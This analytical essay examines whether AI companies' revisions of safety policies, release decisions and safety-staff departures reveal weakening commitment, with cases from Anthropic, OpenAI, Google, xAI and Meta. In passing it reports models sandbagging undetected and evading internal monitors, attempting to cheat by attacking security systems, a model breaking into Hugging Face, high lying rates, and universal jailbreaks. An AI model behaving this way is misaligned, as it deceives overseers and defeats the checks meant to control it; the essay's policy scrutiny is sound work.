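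On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its public share sale that it had met this threshold. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. Anthropic thus declared a major threshold crossed once doing so no longer risked an automatic pause, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. But investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose this under any safety policy. The research may also simply have sped up.

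The figures from earlier in the year suggest that ambiguity would have remained a problem either way. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, thought that the public version understated the acceleration and, by Zinner's account, calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. One would expect an estimate just under the threshold whether the company was reluctant to cross it or its models were getting close to it.

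### Was the promise ever a commitment?

Critics of version 3.0 point to how Anthropic's own staff had described the policy. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Employees took jobs, and outsiders gave Anthropic credit, partly on the understanding that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind. When the company then described its old promises to pause as "implied" (Karnofsky's word), some readers objected that the original commitment had been stronger.

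Their deeper objection is that a promise a company can revise at will is not a commitment. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. A pause commitment is useful mainly when pausing is expensive and competitors are pressing, so a company that gives those reasons for dropping the commitment is dropping it under the conditions it was meant for.

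Anthropic can answer that it foresaw the difficulty. It explained in February that in 2023 it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped governments would be helping by then. Governments moved more slowly than that. This answer defends Anthropic's sincerity better than it defends the original wording, because if the company knew in 2023 that it might need governments' help to keep the later promises, it could have made that condition as prominent as the promises.

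Still, Williams and Freund report that revising the policy led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments. The promise therefore did tie the company's hands a little, in the signalling theory sense that breaking it did some harm to the company, but not enough to make Anthropic keep it when it thought the stakes were high. Outsiders have good reason to trust its remaining promises about distant situations less than they trusted the pause commitment.

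### Why two GovAI researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment. They feared that the company would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk but defended the release would attract less attention. Finally, they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency.

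Their view became more positive after a closer reading. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, falling behind less careful rivals. It could keep the commitment on paper and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third. They also liked that the Risk Reports covered internal models, that the Roadmap set concrete goals, and that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

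They changed their minds partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the loss of the pause commitment troubled them less than it troubled others. If they were right, the revision revealed that Anthropic already gave safety less weight than its promise had suggested, rather than reducing that weight. The date of a revision is therefore a poor guide to when drift happened, if it happened at all. Anthropic might have cared less about safety by February 2026 than it did in 2023, or it might have promised too much in 2023 and cared the same amount throughout.

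Williams and Freund kept several of their criticisms. They objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They said it could have promised minimum staffing for the Roadmap, or board approval before releasing the most capable models, without giving up much. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since partly addressed that last point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation that would include compulsory audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

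He also still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Yet on the day the essay appeared, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. An outsider could not have predicted this pause from the policy's text alone. In version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where its competitor commitments didn't require it, but did not promise to.

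### A second framework for the law

Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, including those of California's SB 53. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains, in the company's words, a "voluntary framework".

Critics call the compliance document weaker because it separates Anthropic's legal duties from the more ambitious promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, the company can revise or fall short of the Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily breaking the law. The public would probably still judge the company by the better-known policy, and might wrongly assume that California could enforce it.

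Anthropic defends the split by saying that the two documents serve different purposes. Laws define catastrophic risk with specific numerical limits, while the policy uses the phrase in its ordinary sense. Anthropic also wants the policy to focus on the few measures it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation. A single legally binding document might also contain fewer promises, because lawyers would have good reason to cut any that could lead to a fine.

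Both sides have a point, so outsiders now have two texts to watch, the compliance framework and the voluntary policy. A cut to the framework would be more concerning than a similar cut to the policy, because it would lower the minimum that a court could hold the company to.

### Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework and added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An outsider could therefore see when OpenAI used the clause, as long as OpenAI followed these conditions.

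In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that AI might change people's beliefs on a large scale, from the framework's tracked dangers. It moved the subject to its usage rules and its guidance on how models should behave. That may be sensible, since propaganda harms people differently from a biological weapon and may need different remedies. But the move also took persuasion out of the only document in which a bad test result could block a release.

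Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this. The requirement mattered because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the standard version doesn't show.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) takes a different approach to the same document, using affordance theory, which studies how objects allow, encourage or prevent actions. The paper classifies each provision by whether it demands an action, requests or encourages one, or leaves the choice open. It finds that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, and allows OpenAI's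 chief executive to release more dangerous ones. This is a useful corrective to judging a framework by its tone. But it measures what the text permits, and a company may do far more than the text requires. The method would reveal more about drift if someone applied it to successive versions and counted how many demands had become requests.

Google DeepMind has weakened its Frontier Safety Framework in some ways and strengthened it in others. The February 2025 version described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that Google DeepMind might adopt them only if others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. It also expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control.

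A safety standard can depend on rivals even without a competitor clause, as Meta's framework of February 2025 shows. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a rival has released a model with the same ability, Meta's model may no longer "uniquely enable" that scenario. Meta's obligation can then shrink without any revision to the framework, so someone who compared only the successive texts would miss the change.

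Several leading developers have made similar changes, so one such revision is only weak evidence about the company that made it. Competition pressures careful and careless companies alike, and both may respond by making their promises conditional. Details that vary more between companies are better evidence.

### How to read a revision

One such detail is whether the company announced the change. Anthropic does fairly well here. It published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day it took effect, keeps old versions online and supplies marked-up comparisons for most of the later ones. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But the changelog for version 3.0 describes it only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post, so outsiders had to compare the texts to notice that nuclear weapons had been removed. Zinner also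 found no separate announcement in November that Anthropic had met its AI research threshold. OpenAI's unlisted change looks more worrying, but it could also be an oversight by whoever compiled the list. An oversight would be more likely if OpenAI corrected the list after someone pointed out the omission.

Timing is harder to explain away. A company has the strongest motive to remove a rule just before the rule would cost it something, and several of Anthropic's revisions came at such moments:

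- In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests had not been designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for, and dropped the fixed buffer.
- On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that same month.
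- On 10 February 2026 it judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old AI research threshold, but called it "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold.
- On 8 July 2026 it rewrote the new AI research threshold, one week before the date by which METR thinks its models may have crossed it.

Each case has an innocent explanation. People often discover that a rule is badly written when they first try to apply it, so even a company with no wish to escape its thresholds would tend to revise them around the time it reached them. Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had produced rushed tests, and that the insiders it excluded in 2025 had little bearing on the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. In February 2026 it was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which covered part of what the abolished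 threshold would have required. It also declared the July threshold met four months after rewriting it, so that edit did little to help it avoid the threshold. But if a company only revises rules to require less work, and always just before they apply, bad drafting becomes a less convincing explanation each time.

It also matters whether the company replaced what it removed with something outsiders can check. Outsiders could check Anthropic's first Risk Report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the report. Outsiders could not have publicly disputed an unwritten internal judgement in this way. The policy did not yet require an outside review of that report, so Anthropic had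 exposed itself to more criticism than it had to. A company that wanted only to appear open would have had reason to avoid this.

The Roadmap is easier for the company to satisfy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic compared the system with the outside researchers it pays to look for such weaknesses. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could clearly have missed it, unlike a goal of "thorough testing", but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal, a policy proposal on the speed of AI research. Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic publishes the proposal on time, but that would reveal little about how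 carefully it builds its models.

Finally, a revision can change what the company does now or only what it must do later. If Anthropic had switched off its classifiers in February 2026, people would have been less safe the next day. It kept them, and Williams and Freund count this heavily in its favour. For detecting drift, however, a cut to future duties deserves nearly as much attention as a cut to current safeguards. A company has already paid for its current safeguards, and customers may have come to expect them. It still has to find the money and time for future duties, so if it had begun to care less about safety, it would probably cut those first.

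A developer can also fall short of its safety policy without changing the text. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in classifiers it had promised to maintain, and retroactively lowered its assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody could have found the gap by comparing versions of the policy, and outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic had to write the report.

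## What do release decisions show?

Outsiders have to judge whether a developer keeps its promises by what it does, and its most visible action is releasing a new model. By then the developer has paid for the training and can start to earn the money back, but its safety framework may require it to wait, restrict access or build an expensive safeguard first. The developer made that promise at little expense, but keeping it now means losing sales, often while a rival is preparing its own launch.

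### What outsiders can see on release day

Outsiders can usually see a model's release date, the developer's rating of its risk, its system card and a description of its safeguards. The date is exact, but it shows little about the testing unless the developer also discloses when testing began. The developer assigns the risk rating itself and can change how that rating affects release. Until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the rules it adopted that month, it may release a "High" model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

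A system card can contain much more, including results that reflect badly on the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) discloses that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed only about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests). Testers in OpenAI's own campaign found six. OpenAI promised to fix those six but decided that they need not block the launch, because of how they worked and because it had other safeguards in place. Outsiders can dispute that decision because they know some of the evidence behind it, but they have seen only a summary, since OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report private.

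Some rules also apply before release, while only the developer's staff are using the model. Outsiders may not learn how the developer has been interpreting these rules until release day, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against misuse before releasing it. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

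OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model passed all three of the company's warning tests. OpenAI admitted in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough to support the safeguards report that internal deployment would require. The monitoring system checked the model's actions only after they happened, so it could not stop harm in progress.

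The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore violating California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and a spokesperson told Fortune that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

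Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that critics were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous, and thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

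The framework's text gives OpenAI more support than OpenAI's critics allow. Its rules are in a table that lists risks in one column and "risk-specific" safeguards in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains why a misaligned model with strong cyber skills would be dangerous. If the safeguards are meant to address the risks beside them, it is reasonable to apply the condition to the safeguards too. Another table also links a misalignment report to long-range autonomy. However, the requirement itself contains no condition, and readers would naturally look there to learn what OpenAI had promised.

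OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It rated the model High because it could not rule out dangerous cyber ability. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, yet it resolved that uncertainty in its own favor. The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers watched it make progress over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber ability, it would have applied the safeguards until it had a better test.

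That would have burdened OpenAI in a way customers wouldn't have noticed. Its staff were using the model to write software, so the company would have had to build stronger monitoring quickly or restrict one of its most useful tools. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did restrict outside customers, delaying full access for those who wanted to automate the model at scale and reserving sensitive cyber work for vetted security professionals. A company that had stopped caring about misuse would have been unlikely to do this, although even such a company would have had reason to fear the publicity if criminals used its newest product.

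OpenAI disclosed the problem itself in the system card, and outsiders might otherwise never have known that its internal monitoring fell short. But saying nothing could have been risky, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance. Since May 2026 the company has had a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) for legal requirements, much as Anthropic does, and a similar dispute today might depend on that document instead.

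### Google's updated model and xAI's limit on lying

Google's dispute began a week later, over whether a release needed new tests at all. Google had promised to evaluate any model update that brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a setting in which its Gemini 3 model reasons longer before answering. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

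The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

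Google's first answer does not settle the matter even if it is true, because the rule concerns performance, and a developer can greatly improve a model's performance by giving it more time to think, without changing the underlying model. The second answer, if true, would settle it, because the promise as Gallagher quotes it is to run evaluations, with no requirement to publish them that week. A higher score on puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become better at helping people build weapons. So the evidence does not establish a breach. Google could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the dates of the additional evaluations and identifying the model it tested.

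xAI's rule left much less room for argument because it contained a number. In August 2025, by Gallagher's account, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to state things it otherwise treats as false. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company explained that the model was designed for coding, so the limit did not apply.

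This argument has some merit, because MASK mostly concerns a model's statements to people, and a programmer can often check code by running it. But the rule as Gallagher reports it has no exception for coding models, and xAI had only just written it, when it must have known, or could easily have found out, that it was about to launch one. Gallagher also objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. A model that misreports whether it has run a test or deleted a file can do real damage before anyone notices.

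xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) Perhaps xAI worked on the model's honesty until it was good enough, which is what a limit is for. It may also have trained the model to do well on that particular test. A score just under the line fits both explanations, and someone would have to test the model's honesty in other ways to tell them apart.

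Of the three cases, xAI's looks most like a breach. But all the details of the Google and xAI disputes come from a critic, Gallagher, and either company may have a fuller defence than Gallagher relays.

### What did OpenAI halt for Astra?

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first of these companies to face the strictest rule in its framework. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. A model reaches the threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

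It announced what it was doing in three posts, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The table combines them with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which the company published on the day of the release:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
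| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model; paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold; continued some Astra training and testing |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical; judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
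| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI therefore stopped part of Astra's development and continued the rest. Axios described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but the framework's word is "halt".

Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when it had "specified" its standards. On 7 August it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If that list was the Critical standard, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending the halt, and it did more than the rule required by pausing work that fell short. But on 18 August the company said it had defined its security requirements over the preceding weeks and had started to implement them. It also wanted an approach that went beyond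 its current framework, which it was now rewriting, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unless OpenAI shows that it had a finished standard on 7 August, outsiders can't tell whether it complied with the rule or adapted the rule as it went along.

The halt commitment had been vague from the start, and OpenAI hadn't defined the missing standard in the sixteen months before it needed one. That is a sign of poor preparation at least, since OpenAI's framework was supposed to prepare it for this situation. The delay may have been innocent, because it is difficult to design protections for a model that doesn't exist yet.

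OpenAI did give up computing power and research time. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of this would have happened anyway, because any competent firm would have tightened its security after the embarrassment that led to the two-week pause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The longer hold on the largest training run is better evidence of concern about what future models might do, although it ended within about three weeks of the first Critical warning.

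The rating also counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI could have left Astra at "cannot rule out" and avoided announcing that it was about to sell a model with Critical abilities. It also justified the release by arguing that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, rather than by using the competitor clause in its framework.

The evidence for that argument was mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second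 line of defence behind the model's own good behaviour, so it released the model with a known weakness in that second line. Six days later it added to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A more cautious company might have waited, but OpenAI did not hide the problem, which it described in the launch summary.

OpenAI's handling of Astra also helps clarify the earlier dispute. OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber ability and its "ability to act autonomously", the same two conditions it had proposed in February. This time it accepted that the model met both, and it built monitoring that could call in staff to stop the work. Its reading of the rule therefore did not exempt it from safeguards permanently, but it did let OpenAI build this protection six months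 later than it otherwise would have had to.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical, is a better test of the halt rule. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) on 17 November, about eleven weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra. By then it could no longer plead, as it could in August, that it was applying the rule for the first time, so outsiders can reasonably expect OpenAI to have adopted a written Critical standard before developing the new model further.

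### Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos?

Decisions to delay a release need as much scrutiny as decisions to rush one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, Anthropic gave access to just a few selected partners, who used the models to defend computer systems. According to Constantin's *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had been waiting for stronger cyber safeguards and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

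He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who had also challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Mythos decision was one of nine that he called safe but commercially costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but suspects that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, compelled several of them. Amodei grants that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

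On 24 February, the month the delay began, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. By Amodei's account, it then spent about four months doing something very similar without being obliged to, which makes it hard to judge the company by its policy. A reader might suspect that Anthropic dropped the promise because it now had a model that could trigger it. That could be true even if the delay was sincere, since Anthropic may have wanted to hold Mythos back and also to decide for itself when to stop.

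Several ordinary commercial motives could have produced the same delay. Anthropic might have lacked the chips to serve a large new model to everyone. The model might have been too expensive for most customers. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Finally, the selected partners might have been valuable customers in their own right. These are hypotheses, and each one would leave different evidence:

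| Explanation for the delay | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Anthropic listed the safeguards it needed in advance and released the model when they passed their tests | The safeguards were ready long before June |
| Computing capacity | The release followed the arrival of new chips | Anthropic had enough spare chips in the spring |
| Price | Few customers bought the model at its June price | Customers were ready to pay that price months earlier |
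| Publicity | Managers chose the restricted launch for the attention it would bring | Anthropic would have preferred to keep the model quiet but had to warn defenders |
| Sales to partners | Anthropic chose the partners for what they would pay | It chose those who maintained important software, whatever they could pay |

More than one obstacle may have been real, in which case the last one to be resolved set the release date. If the chips had arrived in April and the safeguards had been ready in June, Anthropic would have given up two months of general sales for safety, and only those two months would be evidence of its motives. If the order had been reversed, Anthropic would have given up no sales for safety, however sincerely it had worked on the safeguards.

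Most of this evidence is inside the company. Outsiders can compare prices and look for signs of a chip shortage, such as tighter usage limits for existing customers. The accounts a company publishes when it sells shares may also show how much the partners paid. The most useful document would be a dated list of launch conditions from February or March, because Anthropic would have written it before knowing when each obstacle would disappear.

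The cost Amodei describes is plausible, since a model's first months on the market are its most profitable. By October Anthropic was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the four-month delay took up much of the time in which Anthropic could have sold something nobody else had. If Anthropic had enough chips to serve Mythos during those months, the delay is among the strongest signs of restraint by any leading developer. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the delay also gave defenders time to fix flaws before other people could use the model to find them.

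Critics also accused OpenAI of exaggerating a model's danger to get attention in 2019. That February, the company announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model in November. OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2, so the delay cost it few or no sales. It may have been sincere, but a company that only wanted publicity could easily have done the same.

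### Which features of a release are diagnostic?

A fast release is sometimes a warning sign, but speed alone shows little. Developers now release models more often and have automated many of their tests, and OpenAI openly calls in its framework for tests that can keep up with more frequent launches. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The short testing period was less worrying than an insider's complaint that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A longer test would not have helped if managers would have launched regardless of the results.

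An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of sign matters. Suppose that 80 percent of drifting companies shorten their testing in a given year, and so do 60 percent of other companies. An observer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a company was drifting would raise that estimate only to 57 percent after learning that it had shortened its testing. Now suppose that 30 percent of drifting companies reinterpret a safety rule in their own favour just as it starts to apply, compared with 5 percent of others. Seeing a company do this would raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 86 percent. If the company didn't do this, the estimate would fall only to 42 percent, because most drifting companies wouldn't do it either.

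A late reinterpretation is informative because a company that still gave safety the weight it promised would have other options. It could follow the stricter reading until it had clarified the text, delay the launch, or let outsiders settle the question. xAI's exemption for coding models closely fits the suspicious pattern. OpenAI's reading in February fits less well, because the text partly supported it and the company later applied the rule despite a significant disadvantage to itself. The 5 percent in the example would be too low for a case like that, so an observer should change their estimate less. If OpenAI found another convenient ambiguity the next time a rule became burdensome, that would be considerably stronger evidence of drift.

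A high risk rating often means that the developer tested seriously and admitted what it found, so it is not a sign of drift. A large jump in a benchmark score may mean that the old evaluations no longer apply, but it doesn't show that the developer has neglected safety.

Counting disputes can mislead outsiders, because a simple tally would make the more open company look worse. OpenAI gave its critics most of their material by publishing a long system card. Google published little about its additional Deep Think evaluations, which gave them less to criticise. Silence after a direct question can also be evidence, particularly when the answer would be harmless. For example, a company that had run a test on time would lose almost nothing by giving the date.

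## What do departures and reorganisations of safety staff show?

Most of what outsiders know about an AI company's policies and releases comes from the company itself. Its safety staff know more because they have watched managers make the decisions, and some of them talk when they leave. Their departures also attract much more attention than an edit to a safety framework. People leave jobs and companies reorganise for many reasons, but journalists often treat each departure as evidence that the company has stopped caring about safety.

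### What a safety team can lose

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, has six people who test its models for dangerous abilities, and that their manager can stop a launch. Four things could then happen:

- The manager leaves for a university.
- Larkfield dissolves the team.
- Larkfield moves the testers into its product groups, where they go on running the same tests.
- Larkfield lets its sales director overrule anyone who tries to stop a launch.

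Only the sales director's new power directly changes what Larkfield does with a dangerous model. Losing the manager or the team may weaken the testing, but Larkfield could appoint a successor who is just as stubborn. Outsiders would probably hear about the manager's exit within hours, but they might never hear about the sales director's new power, because Larkfield could grant it without anyone leaving or moving teams.

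In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, to work on AI reasoning. It did not announce the change publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's judgement, but if it is right, Mądry's transfer mattered more than most of that year's resignations. Another former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so "siloed" that even staff couldn't tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

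### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has closed or reorganised its safety teams several times. Outsiders usually learn who left and where the work went, but rarely what happened to the power to delay a release.

| Date | What changed | Where the work went | Known effect on the power to delay a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Both leaders of Superalignment left; OpenAI dissolved the team | Some members continued similar work in other teams | None known |
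| July 2024 | OpenAI reassigned the head of Preparedness | A new head took over the team | Possible loss of an influential voice |
| October 2024 | The leader of AGI Readiness left; OpenAI dissolved the team | Several other teams | None known; the leader's role was to advise |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment | Its seven employees moved to other teams | None known |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left; OpenAI merged safety and research | Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | Unclear |
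| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbanded Preparedness, which it denies | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Unclear |

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best evidence of drift in the table, because OpenAI had made the team a numerical promise. It founded the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the work. Lawfare notes that this was a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

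The pledge covered the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for use over four years, so a slow first year did not strictly break it. In the summer of 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20 percent for safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is easier to keep because stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers counts towards it, and OpenAI needs to do that anyway to sell its products. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

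AGI Readiness had a broader and vaguer job, advising OpenAI on how well the company and the world were preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, explaining that he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

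According to The Obsolete Newsletter, which reproduced his farewell message, Brundage was arranging to hand some projects to the new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had set up to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company then dissolved that team as well. Each transfer may have been sensible, but outsiders can hardly find out what happened to projects that changed hands twice in about sixteen months.

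The July 2026 changes affected people closer to release decisions. Heidecke's work had included tests for dangerous abilities. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Heidecke, and that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

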